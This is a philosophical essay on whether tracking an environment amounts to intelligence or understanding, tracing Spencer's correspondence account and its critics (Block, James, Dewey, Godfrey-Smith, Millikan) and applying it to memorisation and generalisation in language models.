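# Tracking the Environment and Understanding It: Functional Criteria for Intelligence in Learned Systems

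## The question and the terms it needs

A functional criterion for intelligence is a test based on what causes a system's internal states, how they affect one another and what behaviour they produce. It does not depend on what the system is made of, such as neurons or silicon, or on what, if anything, it feels like to be that system. One of the oldest criteria of this kind comes from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who described mind as an adjustment of inner relations to outer ones. On the correspondence account, which grew out of his work, a mind is more intelligent the better and more widely its inner relations match relations in its environment.

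The main worry about this account is that it may count too many things as intelligent. A thermostat, an answer table and a language model all fit their surroundings. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. The table lists the right answer to every question in an exam, so anyone who copies from it gets full marks. The language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text, and it can often work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the only praise anyone offers for a colleague is that he is always on time, and models correctly infer that people may not think very highly of him.

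In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued, partly as a provocation, that one may ascribe three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. But he saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the device. The thermostat has one state for the whole sentence and no separate part for "cold" that it could use elsewhere.

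The table is a harder case because its performance is perfect. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table for conversation. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of characters in an hour, so programmers could in principle write down every possible opening remark, one sensible reply to each, every possible response to that reply, and so on until the hour runs out. A machine that looked up its replies in this tree would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block concludes that the machine has the intelligence of a jukebox, since the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand. No such table could physically exist, but Block only needs it to be conceivable because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as passing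 the test. Under that definition, an unintelligent machine that passes would be a contradiction.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that denying intelligence to a lookup table is not just prejudice against machines that work differently from us. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the table because looking up a stored reply is an unintelligent way to produce it. This seems right, but it leaves open which ways of producing an answer are intelligent, and a functional criterion has to specify them.

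### How a learned system works

A designer chose the thermostat's response and somebody typed in the table, but a language model is a learned system, whose rules nobody writes down. This means that its behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes little by little to reduce the system's errors on a set of examples.

For example, suppose a learned system has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and computes its output as *a* times the input plus *b*. The examples, or training data, are three pairs: input 1 goes with target output 3, 2 with 5, and 3 with 7. If training starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the system's outputs are 1, 2 and 3, which are too low by 2, 3 and 4. The squares of those errors add up to 29. Raising *a* to 1.5 lowers the total to 12.5. Training repeats such small changes, always in a direction that lowers the total,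 until it reaches *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, where the error is zero.

Suppose the system then receives an input that training never used, such as 10, where the right answer is 21. Researchers call such unseen examples test data. The trained system outputs 21. A table of the three original pairs also has zero error on the training data, so training scores can't distinguish it from the trained system, but it has no entry for 10. The trained system generalises because it has picked up a regularity that new cases share with old ones, while the table memorises, which means its success depends on stored cases.

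They also differ in size. With a thousand pairs on the same line, the table needs a thousand entries, while the learned system still needs two numbers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses this to make the distinction precise. A hypothesis *H* about some data *D* captures a pattern only if L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*) < L(*D*), where L is a length in bits. Stating the hypothesis and whatever it fails to predict must take less space than listing the data. A pure memoriser saves no space, and its description grows with the number of examples.

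A language model follows the same scheme on a larger scale. The input is a stretch of text, the output is a probability for each possible next word (strictly a "token", which may be a fragment of a word), and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Instead of one straight line, the model uses a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple formulas. Freeborn notes that for the most common type of network, the result is a huge number of flat pieces joined at their edges. Taken literally, these networks are elaborate curve fitters. People disagree about whether a curve fitter can also understand something.

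### Telling memorisation from generalisation

It is easy to see what training has done to a model with two parameters and three pairs, but much harder with billions of parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data include the question of what 2 to the power of 100 is, together with its 31-digit answer. If the model later produces those digits, the output alone doesn't show whether it stored them or calculated them.

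Their solution is to measure memorisation in bits. They compare the shortest description of an example given a reference model, which approximates the general process behind the data, with the shortest description when the trained model is also available. The memorisation of an example *x* is the difference in length, H(*x* | θ) − H(*x* | θ, θ̂), where H is the length of the shortest description, θ the reference model and θ̂ the trained one. If the reference model can do arithmetic, the answer to 2 to the power of 100 already has a short description, so little of it can count as memorised.

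Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training networks on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise, so a model can compress them only by storing them. GPT-style models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised until they reached that capacity, then memorised particular samples less as they began to learn reusable patterns.

This makes it hard to think of a large language model as one big table. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters could hold some 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in two thousand, and text can't be compressed that much. Their own models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so this is an extrapolation. The measure can also be wrong for real text, where the reference model is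 a larger network trained on the same passages and more. If that network has memorised a passage, the method will wrongly credit the smaller model with generalisation.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by using data from a process they know completely. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses sequences from a known grammar. On its scale, a model that has learned nothing scores 0 bits and one with complete knowledge of the grammar scores −14.51. While scores on familiar and unfamiliar sequences fall together, the model is learning the grammar. If the score on familiar sequences drops below −14.51, knowledge of the grammar can't explain it, so the model must have stored facts about which sequences it saw.

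Real systems both memorise and generalise. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them, but the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. So a network's ability to memorise does not show that it has only memorised.

### Why it matters whether a system only tracks

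A network can generalise without understanding. Freeborn describes a small experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a network to return whatever number he gave it, using only even numbers as examples. It worked on even numbers it had not seen, but gave nonsense for odd numbers. The network had found a regularity that held for the new even numbers, but not the one a person would have wanted.

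The question matters in practice because a system that merely tracks a condition, meaning only that its state depends reliably on that condition, can do very well while its circumstances stay the same but fail when they change. A thermostat with a lamp next to it will turn off the heating in a cold house. An image classifier may rely on the background of a picture instead of the animal in it. Ordinary test data often won't reveal such a weakness, because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental correlations. Marcus's network would have passed any test that used only nearby even numbers. A hospital or bank that relies on such a system may not discover the problem until conditions have changed.

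Networks correctly handle a great many inputs that fall outside the range of their training examples. Freeborn cites Balestriero and colleagues, who showed that when inputs have more than about a hundred dimensions, as nearly all real ones do, almost every new input falls outside the region that the training examples span. A single failure also does not prove that a system has no understanding, since people make mistakes about things they understand fairly well. Which changes a system can handle matters more than any one failure.

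### Three claims about adjustment

People who connect mind with adjustment to an environment have made at least three different claims, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for support for another.

The most modest claim concerns what minds are for. In *Naturalism and teleology*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) calls his version the environmental complexity thesis: the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. This may well be true, but it gives no test for intelligence. Immune systems and thick fur also help animals deal with complex environments. Even if cognition has this function, other things that serve it need not be cognition, and a mind that serves it better need not be more intelligent. A review in Times Higher Education pointed out that the thesis doesn't depend on any particular theory of how cognition works. That is an advantage in explaining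 why minds exist, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a given machine has one.

A different claim is that adjustment is evidence of intelligence, so a system that copes well in many conditions is probably intelligent. Block accepts something like this when he says that performance is evidence for competence. Such evidence can mislead, and learning how the result came about can weaken it. For example, an examiner who finds the answer table in a candidate's pocket will stop treating full marks as a sign of understanding.

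The boldest claim, made by the full form of the correspondence account, is that intelligence consists in adjustment, so that once the adjustment is complete nothing further could be missing. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, though not the claim about evidence. If "adjustment" just means giving the right outputs, Block's conversation table is such a counterexample. It is less clear that the table refutes Spencer's version, which is about relations among inner states. In a table of sums, one could change the entry for 7 + 5 without changing the entry for 5 + 7. So a defender can say that such a table matches the answers but not the relations between them. Whether this reply works depends on which relations have to match, and the word "adjustment" does not specify them.

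Only the claims about evidence and about what intelligence consists in supply a criterion, and for either, one must still choose what to examine. A behavioural criterion concerns a system's outputs, including those it would produce in other circumstances. A functional criterion also covers the inner states that lead to those outputs, but only their roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the difference with a man who believes it will rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. No single piece of behaviour goes with his belief. On a functionalist view, the state counts as a belief because of how it combines with his other states, such as his desires. Block has doubts about functionalism, so his argument against behavioural tests is not necessarily an argument for functional ones.

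### Understanding, intelligence and consciousness

These are three different things to ascribe to a system, but people tend to ascribe or deny them all at once. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who believes that today's language models are intelligent, understand language and can have experiences as humans do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that AI systems are not as smart as a household cat and do not understand the world. Nguyen thinks much of this kind of conflict comes from using one word for several things. McCarthy advised ascribing mental qualities one at a time and ignoring the objection that a machine has none of them unless it also has some other quality the objector favours.

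"Intelligence" describes a system as a whole. Nguyen lists learning, planning, reasoning, adaptability and efficiency among its dimensions, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Block notes that in the debate over the Turing test, the word means something like having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than others. The correspondence account has to address both senses, because it describes minds as more or less intelligent.

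Freeborn treats understanding as a relation between an agent and certain properties of a target, so an agent can understand planetary orbits well and tides badly. He also thinks that an athlete who reliably catches balls understands something about how they move, even if the athlete knows no physics. Accounts differ on what else understanding requires. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a machine can count as understanding on one account and fail on another that requires a satisfactory internal model of the world. Evidence about how the machine works internally also matters. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that attempts to reverse-engineer language models' computations have made it increasingly hard to maintain that the models only match surface statistics of words.

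A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The correspondence account does not depend on whether a system is conscious, and the dispute about adjustment concerns intelligence and understanding. Freeborn's account of understanding explicitly does not require conscious awareness. Even if someone showed that a network has an accurate internal model of chess and uses it to choose its moves, it would still be an open question whether the network feels anything.

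## Spencer's account of mind as adjustment to the environment

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) was largely self-taught and never held a university post, but for half a century he was among the best-known thinkers in the English-speaking world. He published *The Principles of Psychology* in 1855, four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In its "General Synthesis" he argues that mind and life are both forms of adjustment to an environment, and in the "Special Synthesis" he uses this idea to explain reflexes, instinct, memory and reason. In *Spencer's version*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) cautiously calls Spencer the first person he knows of to center a theory of the mind's place in nature on the handling of environmental complexity. Caution is needed because Spencer owed a good deal to earlier empiricists and evolutionists, and many historians find him unoriginal.

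### Life as adjustment

Spencer begins with life because he thinks that no line separates it from mind. In his view, the steps from an infant's sucking reflex to an adult's reasoning are so small that nobody could say at which one intelligence begins. A formula for intelligence must therefore cover bodily processes too. He looks for it by comparing two very different activities of living things, digesting food and drawing an inference. Both consist of changes that follow one another, overlap, differ in kind and depend on each other in a definite way. Each of these features excludes some lifeless thing that slightly resembles a living one. For example, a steam engine repeats the same few changes, while a cloud's changes are varied but don't depend on each other in any definite way.

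Spencer then adds what he considers most distinctive of life, that living things respond in ways that suit their circumstances. People who wonder whether an animal is dead will poke it or shout at it, and they recognise a fitting response as a sign of life. A spider rushes out when something gently shakes its web, but stays inside when the shaking is violent. With this fit included, Spencer defines life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations".

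Spencer's definition is about relations, so no inner state has to resemble anything outside. In his example, a stag catches the scent of a hunter. The scent is linked to danger in the stag's surroundings, and the stag's impression of the scent is linked to running away. Spencer calls this match between the inner and outer links correspondence.

Spencer then considers the storm-glass, a vessel of liquid in which crystals formed and dissolved, supposedly in step with the coming weather. It is an awkward case because its inner state depends on the weather and so seems to correspond to it. Spencer denies that they correspond, because the weather changes the crystals and nothing further follows. With a living thing, one outside change, A, leads to another, *a*. A also produces a change C inside the living thing, which leads to a further change *c* that suits *a*. For example, something blocks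 the light near a small sea creature (A) and a moment later touches it (*a*). The creature's simple eye registers the shadow (C), and the creature moves (*c*) in anticipation of the touch.

So Spencer already saw that correspondence requires more than a state that depends on the environment. But his standard is low enough for a thermostat to meet. A fall in temperature (A) moves a switch (C), which turns on the heating (*c*) to offset the heat the room will go on losing (*a*). One of Spencer's own examples of adjustment, a creature that breathes faster when its surroundings get colder, has much the same structure.

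Spencer concludes from this definition that the degree of life varies with the degree of correspondence. When a cow eats a plant, someone treads on a worm or a bird starves, the organism dies because its environment changed and it did not change in response. He writes that perfect correspondence would mean "eternal existence and universal knowledge".

Trees and tortoises are a problem for this scale. A tree may live for a thousand years and a tortoise far outlives a dog, though both respond to much less of what happens around them than a dog does. Spencer answers that if long life counts as a high degree of life, then a long series of correspondences counts as a high degree of correspondence. He adds that if the dog ranks above the tortoise because it is more active, its correspondences are also quicker and more complex. This saves the principle, but only by letting the meaning of "degree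 of correspondence" change whenever the meaning of "degree of life" does. It is hard to see what observation could then count against the principle, and it provides no fixed method for comparing the dog with the tortoise.

### How correspondence grows

A yeast cell is near the bottom of Spencer's scale. It floats in its food and responds only to the liquid that touches it. When the liquid gets much hotter or runs out of something the cell needs, the cell's activity stops. Spencer describes several ways other organisms improve on this.

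In Spencer's account, adjustment to the environment varies most obviously in how far it reaches in space. A polyp doesn't move until something touches it, while a vulture responds to things a long way off. A carrier pigeon can find its way home from a hundred miles away, too far to sense the place directly. People extend this reach with maps and telescopes. A merchant can adjust what he pays on one side of the Atlantic to the prices on the other.

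At first, reach in time comes with reach in space, because an animal that sees something coming from a distance has longer to prepare. But many changes, such as fruit ripening or a pool drying up, involve no visible movement and may take thousands of times longer than a chase. Few animals adjust to these slower changes. Spencer's example of one that does is a dog that hides a bone for when it will be hungry again. He does not count birds nesting in spring, since he thinks they respond only to warmth and food that are already present.

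Spencer uses "speciality" to mean fineness of discrimination. A flea trying to escape leaps at random, while a fly moves away from the approaching finger. A deer does better, since it runs from an animal that barks but not from one that bleats. Spencer puts exact science at the top of this scale. A farmer arranges to have enough workers for the harvest some time in August or September, but an astronomer points his instrument at an eclipse at the right minute.

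Spencer admits that it sounds contradictory to call a response both special and general. But a hen that takes cover from a hawk is responding to hawks as a class, so even her fairly special response has some generality. The higher kind of generality concerns relations that hold across things that otherwise look quite different, such as the relation between bulk and weight. Spencer can't point to an animal that clearly shows it, because an abstract relation changes how a creature does other things and produces no action of its own. He does explain how it could arise. If a creature meets the same colour on things of different shapes, and the same shape on things with different smells, its impressions of colour, shape and smell gradually become distinct, until it can respond to each property separately. It must be able to do this before it can notice that two of the properties always go together.

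To illustrate complexity, Spencer compares an archer with a fish that shoots down insects with jets of water. Both hit their targets, and he allows that the fish's response may be as special as the archer's. But he thinks that in the fish, certain visual impressions just set off certain muscles, while the archer aims above the target, and higher still if it is far away, because he knows that things fall as they fly. The comparison is important for the correspondence account because, in his view, the two differ in how they produce the result and not in how good it is.

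### Co-ordination and integration

A complex response also needs its parts to work together, which Spencer calls co-ordination. An animal that runs from a pursuer towards a burrow it can't see has to combine what it sees now with what it saw earlier. Scientific calculation has to combine measurements with general laws, each in the right place. Spencer then says that someone understands a phenomenon when each element and relation in it has a counterpart in their thinking.

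Spencer's example is the law of momentum, which he states as weight multiplied by velocity. To know this law, a person needs something in the mind that stands for weight and something that stands for velocity, which in turn requires ideas of distance and time. The person must also combine weight and velocity in a way that corresponds to multiplication. If any part is missing or in the wrong place, the prediction will be wrong. Spencer adds that the parts of the thought must correspond one by one to the parts of the phenomenon, but need not resemble them in complexity or order.

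Spencer's account of co-ordination sets a much stricter standard than the reply to the storm-glass. Someone could memorise the momentum of a hundred moving bodies and answer correctly for each without having any idea of velocity. By Spencer's standard, that person would not understand momentum.

Integration, the last kind of progress, seems to work in the opposite direction from the others. With practice, changes that a creature once made one at a time merge into almost a single change. An adult takes in at a glance a long word that a child spells out letter by letter. Quick actions depend on this merging. Spencer remarks that higher animals could not make many of their adjustments if they responded as slowly as a snail withdraws into its shell. A skilled billiard player sees how the balls lie and makes the stroke without calculating, and usually spoils it if he stops to think.

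But a response that has become a single step may no longer have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the situation, so two of Spencer's marks of a higher mind can conflict. Spencer could reply that the player went through the parts while learning, or that the parts remain but work too fast for him to notice. Deciding between these replies would require looking inside the player, or at least finding out how he copes with a sloping table.

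Spencer used the same scale to rank human societies, with European science at the top. He placed other peoples lower based on remarks by travellers and schoolteachers. He also used an American claim about Black children as evidence, though he admitted it might come from prejudice. He had no independent measure of correspondence with which to correct these rankings.

### The law of intelligence

In the Special Synthesis, Spencer distinguishes mental life from the rest of life by noting that bodily processes such as digestion and breathing go on at the same time, while thoughts come more or less one at a time. He thinks this difference developed gradually. Each arm of a starfish responds largely on its own, and the pieces of a cut-up centipede keep walking. To respond to many impressions together, an animal needs somewhere for them to meet. Spencer argues that they can't all pass through one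 centre at once, so they must pass through it one after another.

If mental life is a succession of states, a theory of intelligence has to explain why one state follows another. Spencer's "law of intelligence" is meant to explain this. Suppose X and Y are things in the environment, and *x* and *y* are the inner states that stand for them. According to the law, the strength of the tendency for *x* to bring up *y* is proportional to the persistence of the connection between X and Y.

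Examples from earlier in the book illustrate this. Someone who hears two notes on a piano can easily imagine them in the opposite order, since nothing in the world ties them together. People usually turn their heads after a shout, so the thought of a shout readily brings up the thought of a head turning. When we think of a heavy weight breaking its string, we can hardly help thinking of it as falling. The connection in thought is loose in the first case, strong in the second and nearly unbreakable in the third, matching the connection in the world.

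Spencer's law describes an ideal that real minds approach. He thinks that intelligence grows as inner tendencies match outer connections more accurately, in more cases, and for more complex combinations of things. This growth comes from repetition, since each time one mental state follows another, the first becomes a little more likely to bring up the second.

The law is about connections in the world, but repetition can only reflect the connections a creature has met. A child who has met only friendly dogs will form a strong link between dogs and friendliness, which fits the child's experience but may not fit the next dog. Spencer answers that wider experience will correct such mistakes. It often does, though the correction may come too late.

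### Reflex, instinct, memory and reason

Spencer uses the law to argue that the traditional faculties of the mind are stages of one process. In a reflex, a single impression produces a single contraction. The outer connection is so constant that the inner one has become automatic. An instinct is a compound reflex, in which a combination of impressions sets off a combination of movements. An example would be the fish that shoots at insects.

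As the combinations become more complicated, each occurs less often, so the links between inner states are weaker. An impression may then call up others faintly without leading straight to action. In Spencer's view, memory begins this way, because remembering a colour means being, to a slight degree, in the state that seeing it produces. Memory in this sense fades as a link becomes automatic, so an adult who reads a word doesn't recall learning its letters.

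For Spencer, reason appears when a situation is unfamiliar enough to call up conflicting tendencies. For example, an animal might meet something that is the size of its usual prey but smells like an enemy. It neither attacks nor flees at once, and in the pause each tendency brings to mind its usual consequences. The animal then acts on the tendency best supported by past experience. Instinct can therefore turn into reason as life becomes more complex. If the same situation comes up often enough, the response becomes automatic again, something like an instinct.

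Spencer also thought that offspring inherit the effects of their parents' habits, so an individual could be born with some connections that its ancestors had acquired through experience. Biologists have since rejected this as a general account of inheritance, but natural selection can explain many of the same inborn connections, because animals whose reflexes are badly matched to their environment tend to leave fewer young. On either explanation, a creature can satisfy Spencer's law without having learned anything itself.

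Spencer's picture makes a gradual scale of minds plausible, but his account of reason is thin. He describes reason as a pause in which the strongest tendency prevails, and the same thing happens when two springs push against each other. If anything makes the pause intelligent, it is that the animal considers consequences, but Spencer's law requires only that the links have the right strengths.

### A table that obeys the law

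A very simple device can meet this requirement exactly. Suppose the text is "Dogs near cats bark. Cats near dogs purr." The device counts how often each word follows each other word within a sentence, ignoring capital letters, and records the counts as shares.

| Word | What follows it, and how often |
|---|---|
| dogs | near (1/2), purr (1/2) |
| cats | near (1/2), bark (1/2) |
| near | cats (1/2), dogs (1/2) |

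Suppose a machine uses this table to continue a text. Given "dogs", it produces "near" half the time and "purr" the other half. The strength of each inner tendency equals the frequency of the corresponding connection in the text, so the machine satisfies Spencer's law. The same would be true of a machine using a table made from a whole library.

The machine also passes the test that the storm-glass fails. In the text, the word "dogs" (A) leads to another word (*a*). In the machine, reading "dogs" (C) leads to a prediction (*c*) of the next word.

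In the text, however, the dogs bark and the cats purr. The table links "dogs" with "purr" and "cats" with "bark", and it can never produce "dogs bark". It matches which words come next in the text but reverses which animal makes which noise. The law doesn't specify which outer things count, so the table can't be dismissed as an unfair case on the grounds that the law is about animals. William James and John Dewey later raised a related objection, that Spencer had left out the interests that pick out some relations as worth matching.

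One of Spencer's other dimensions is reach. The table's reach is short, since it responds only to the word immediately before, much as a polyp responds only to what touches it. This is easy to improve. A table that uses the last three words will correctly continue "dogs near cats" with "bark" and "cats near dogs" with "purr", because each phrase has its own row. But the number of rows grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible pairs and 10²⁰ possible sequences of five words. A table with a long reach is therefore possible in principle but not in practice.

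Speciality doesn't rule them out, because the table distinguishes every word from every other and gives exact proportions, the sort of numerical precision Spencer admired in science.

The table does badly on generality. Its rows for "dogs" and "cats" have nothing in common, even though both words name animals. It has no row for "foxes", and its other rows don't help predict text that mentions them. The table does not separate the properties of words from the words themselves, which Spencer thought a creature must do before it can notice general relations. Its complexity is low for a similar reason. Each entry leads to one set of predictions, as with the fish, and no general principle contributes to the result as one does with the archer.

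Co-ordination is the strongest argument against the three-word table. In both sentences, the animal mentioned first makes the noise. Someone who understands the sentences must somehow represent which animal that is and combine this with what each animal does. The table gives the right answers, but no part of it represents either fact, so by Spencer's own standard it doesn't understand the text.

But this doesn't quite rule out the table as intelligent, because the dimensions are matters of degree and Spencer insists that intelligence has no starting point. He can place the table very low on the scale, perhaps beside a reflex, but he has no threshold that would exclude it. To exclude it, someone would have to treat generality or co-ordination as a requirement, not just a dimension. Spencer comes close to doing this when he describes understanding, but he does not do it for intelligence.

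Spencer could also reply that his definition requires *continuous* adjustment, which he doubts can include an adjustment that is already complete. A finished table never changes, so perhaps it doesn't qualify. But a machine could keep counting as it reads and update its table after every word. It would then adjust continuously without knowing which animal barks. And if Spencer excluded every fixed connection, he would have to exclude the reflexes and instincts that he counts as the lower stages of mind.

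### The environmental complexity thesis

Spencer's reputation collapsed soon after 1900. When Godfrey-Smith took up Spencer's ideas in 1996, he kept the link between mind and a varied environment but limited himself to the environmental complexity thesis, which is only a claim about what cognition is for.

A simple calculation shows why environmental complexity might make cognition useful. Suppose a plant can grow deep roots, which suit dry years, or shallow roots, which suit wet ones. It scores 1 in a year when its roots suit the weather and 0 otherwise. If eight years in ten are dry, a plant that always grows deep roots scores 0.8 on average. Another plant chooses its roots each year by a cue, such as the temperature in early spring. If the cue is right seven times in ten, this plant averages only 0.7 and would do better to ignore it. If the cue is right nine times in ten, the plant averages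 0.9, so flexibility is worth having as long as the resources it uses lower the score by less than 0.1. If every year were dry, a plant with deep roots would always score 1, and no cue could improve on that.

Godfrey-Smith's book uses models of this general kind, in which organisms vary their behaviour or form with conditions. The models show when responding to a changing environment is worthwhile, but they don't show that an organism that responds has understood anything. The plant that follows a reliable cue needs only one switch, like a thermostat, and the calculation gives the same result whether the response comes from a chemical reaction or a careful study of the climate. So someone who accepts the thesis still needs a separate test to tell which systems understand their surroundings.

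In 1996 Godfrey-Smith defended the thesis as an externalist explanation, one that explains features of an organism by features of its environment. Almost twenty years later, he told Marshall in an interview that he still saw something in the thesis but had been wrong to defend it in this form. He changed his view because of *Mind in Life*, a book by the philosopher Evan Thompson, who treats living things as the source of their own activity. Godfrey-Smith thought that Thompson made too little of outside influences, and recognised the opposite mistake in his own work. Which complexities matter to an organism depends on what the organism is like, and often the organism has helped to produce them. He now prefers an explanation based on feedback, in which organism and environment shape each other.

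Some of Spencer's observations fit this later view better than his own formula does. He noticed that a parasite's effective environment hardly extends beyond its host, and that animals which move more meet more things and so receive more impressions. He also knew that much of each animal's environment consists of other animals, which respond to what it does. But he still described progress as inner relations catching up with outer ones.

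Adjustment is harder to use as a measure of intelligence when an organism can change its surroundings, because it can then improve the fit either by responding to more of what happens or by arranging for less to happen. An animal that digs a burrow and stays in it faces fewer dangers and smaller changes of temperature, so it may be very well adjusted with few responses.

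## Which relations count, and for whose ends

The word table that links "dogs" with "purr" satisfies Spencer's law of intelligence, because the law can apply to the order of words as well as to the behaviour of animals. To call the table mistaken, one has to decide that the animals matter more than the word order. The American psychologist and philosopher William James argued that Spencer couldn't make such a decision without adding something to his definition of mind as adjustment.

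### James's objection

James (1878), in *Remarks on Spencer's definition of mind as correspondence*, starts from the point that everything corresponds in some way to everything else in the same world, as the depth of a puddle corresponds to the amount of rain. Spencer excluded such cases by requiring an inner change to lead to a further change that suits what happens outside, but this leaves open what counts as suiting. For example, a moth circling a candle keeps adjusting its flight to the position of the flame until it burns. Its flight does correspond to the flame, so people who call the moth badly adjusted must mean that this is a bad correspondence for a moth to have.

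So Spencer needs a rule for which correspondences make a mind intelligent. James looked for one in Spencer's work and concluded that Spencer meant the correspondences that help a creature survive or prosper. James grants that this makes the definition usable. But it also adds a goal to what was supposed to be a description of how inner relations match outer ones.

James next claims that this goal does not copy anything outside the animal. The flame is hot, which is a fact about the moth's surroundings, and heat destroys the moth's wings, which is a fact about its body. Neither fact includes a preference for the moth to live. In James's view, the animal itself supplies this interest. If he is right, the interest that determines which correspondences matter can't itself be a correspondence, so Spencer's formula depends on something it leaves out.

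James adds that survival is only one interest among many. Storytellers and musicians may cope badly with nature, yet other people have always been willing to feed them. Two people in the same surroundings can therefore need different correspondences, depending on what each cares about.

James gives a good argument against treating correspondence as the whole of intelligence, but it is easy to take too far. A map's purpose determines whether it should show footpaths or geology, but whether it puts a footpath in the right place depends only on the land. Similarly, interests determine which questions a mind should be able to answer, but they don't usually determine the answers. A defender of the correspondence account can therefore accept James's premises and measure adjustment relative to a stated set of interests, but must then give up a single scale for all minds.

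James himself went further. He wrote that the knower "is not simply a mirror", because people act on their beliefs and so help to make some of them true. A rumour that a bank will fail, for example, can cause it to fail. But such cases are fairly special. People's beliefs about an eclipse don't affect when it happens.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James takes the pursuit of ends, with a choice of means, to be the mark of mind. He compares Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon finds another way to reach her. An experimenter can therefore test for mind by blocking the usual route to an end. A thermostat fails this test because it keeps closing its switch after the boiler has been disconnected. A chess program does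 much better because it looks for another way to win if it loses its queen. But winning is arguably the programmer's end and not the program's, and the test gives no way to settle this.

### Dewey on changing the environment

John Dewey, James's younger ally, thought that Spencer had also got the direction of influence half wrong. *The Need for a Recovery of Philosophy* (1917) argues that no living thing merely receives what its surroundings do to it. Even people who shut themselves away like clams affect what happens to them next. Thinking is part of this activity. Someone whose path keeps flooding can learn when the floods come, or can dig a ditch to stop them.

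Simple measures of fit have trouble when people act to prevent what they expect. Suppose a health officer expects measles outbreaks in five towns and vaccinates the children in all of them, and no outbreak occurs. If we score her by how often her expectations match events, she gets zero out of five. Yet she did well because she was right about what would happen with the vaccine and what would have happened without it. A correspondence account can handle her case if it counts relations between possible actions and their results among the outer relations that a mind should match. The frequencies in a word table are not relations between actions and results.

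Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *The question of correspondence*, distinguishes two disagreements between Spencer and Dewey. The obvious one is about correspondence. Spencer believed that states of mind often correspond to outer conditions because they help the organism adapt to those conditions. Dewey thought that philosophers first imagine a gulf between mind and world, then invent a magical relation to bridge it, and he offered his own account as a replacement. The less obvious disagreement is about whether thought also transforms the world and so changes later experience. Godfrey-Smith considers this disagreement more fundamental and sides with Dewey on it.

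One can accept Dewey's view of action and still keep correspondence. An engineer who digs a canal changes the landscape, but she needs accurate measurements of the ground to make the water flow the right way. A larger change may require more measurements.

Godfrey-Smith (1996) says in *Dewey's version* that the balance between the stable and the unstable in actual environments is also important to Dewey's theory of knowledge. Inquiry would be unnecessary if nothing ever went wrong and useless if nothing were reliable. In the passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Dewey describes thinking as arising from situations that are less satisfactory than those it eventually produces. But a situation is satisfactory only to someone, so Dewey, too, must refer to someone's interests to say when thought has succeeded.

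### Selection as a source of ends

Many philosophers would now answer James by pointing to natural selection. Moths have eyes because earlier moths with similar eyes found food and avoided danger, so there is a fact about what a moth's eyes are for. Ruth Millikan (1984), in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, calls what a trait is for in this sense its proper function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a proper function, because it helps explain why there are hearts today. A heart too damaged to pump still has this function, which is why we can call it defective.

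Proper functions make it possible for an inner state to be wrong. Suppose a hare has an alarm state that comes on when a fox is nearby, but also when the wind rustles a bush. The alarm exists because it helped earlier hares escape from foxes, so it is supposed to indicate foxes and is in error when the wind sets it off. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fox or wind in a bush" and could never be mistaken.

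A state can have a function that it rarely performs. Suppose a fox causes only one in ten of the rustles a hare hears. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a fox loses the hare 50 units on average. A hare that always runs loses 1 unit per rustle, and one that never runs loses an average of 5. Selection will favour the hare that always runs, though nine in ten of its alarms are false. So we can't identify a state's function just from what usually accompanies it, and selection doesn't always favour accuracy.

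The history of selection can be hard to interpret. Fred Dretske (1986), in *Misrepresentation*, discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere these magnets point downwards as well as north, so they guide the bacteria away from the surface water, where oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. The magnets have made an error if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske doubted that the history of so simple a creature could settle which function they have. Millikan answers by looking at the part of the organism that uses the magnets' orientation. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped earlier bacteria only when there was little oxygen in that direction, so she takes the magnets' function to be to indicate where there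 is little oxygen.

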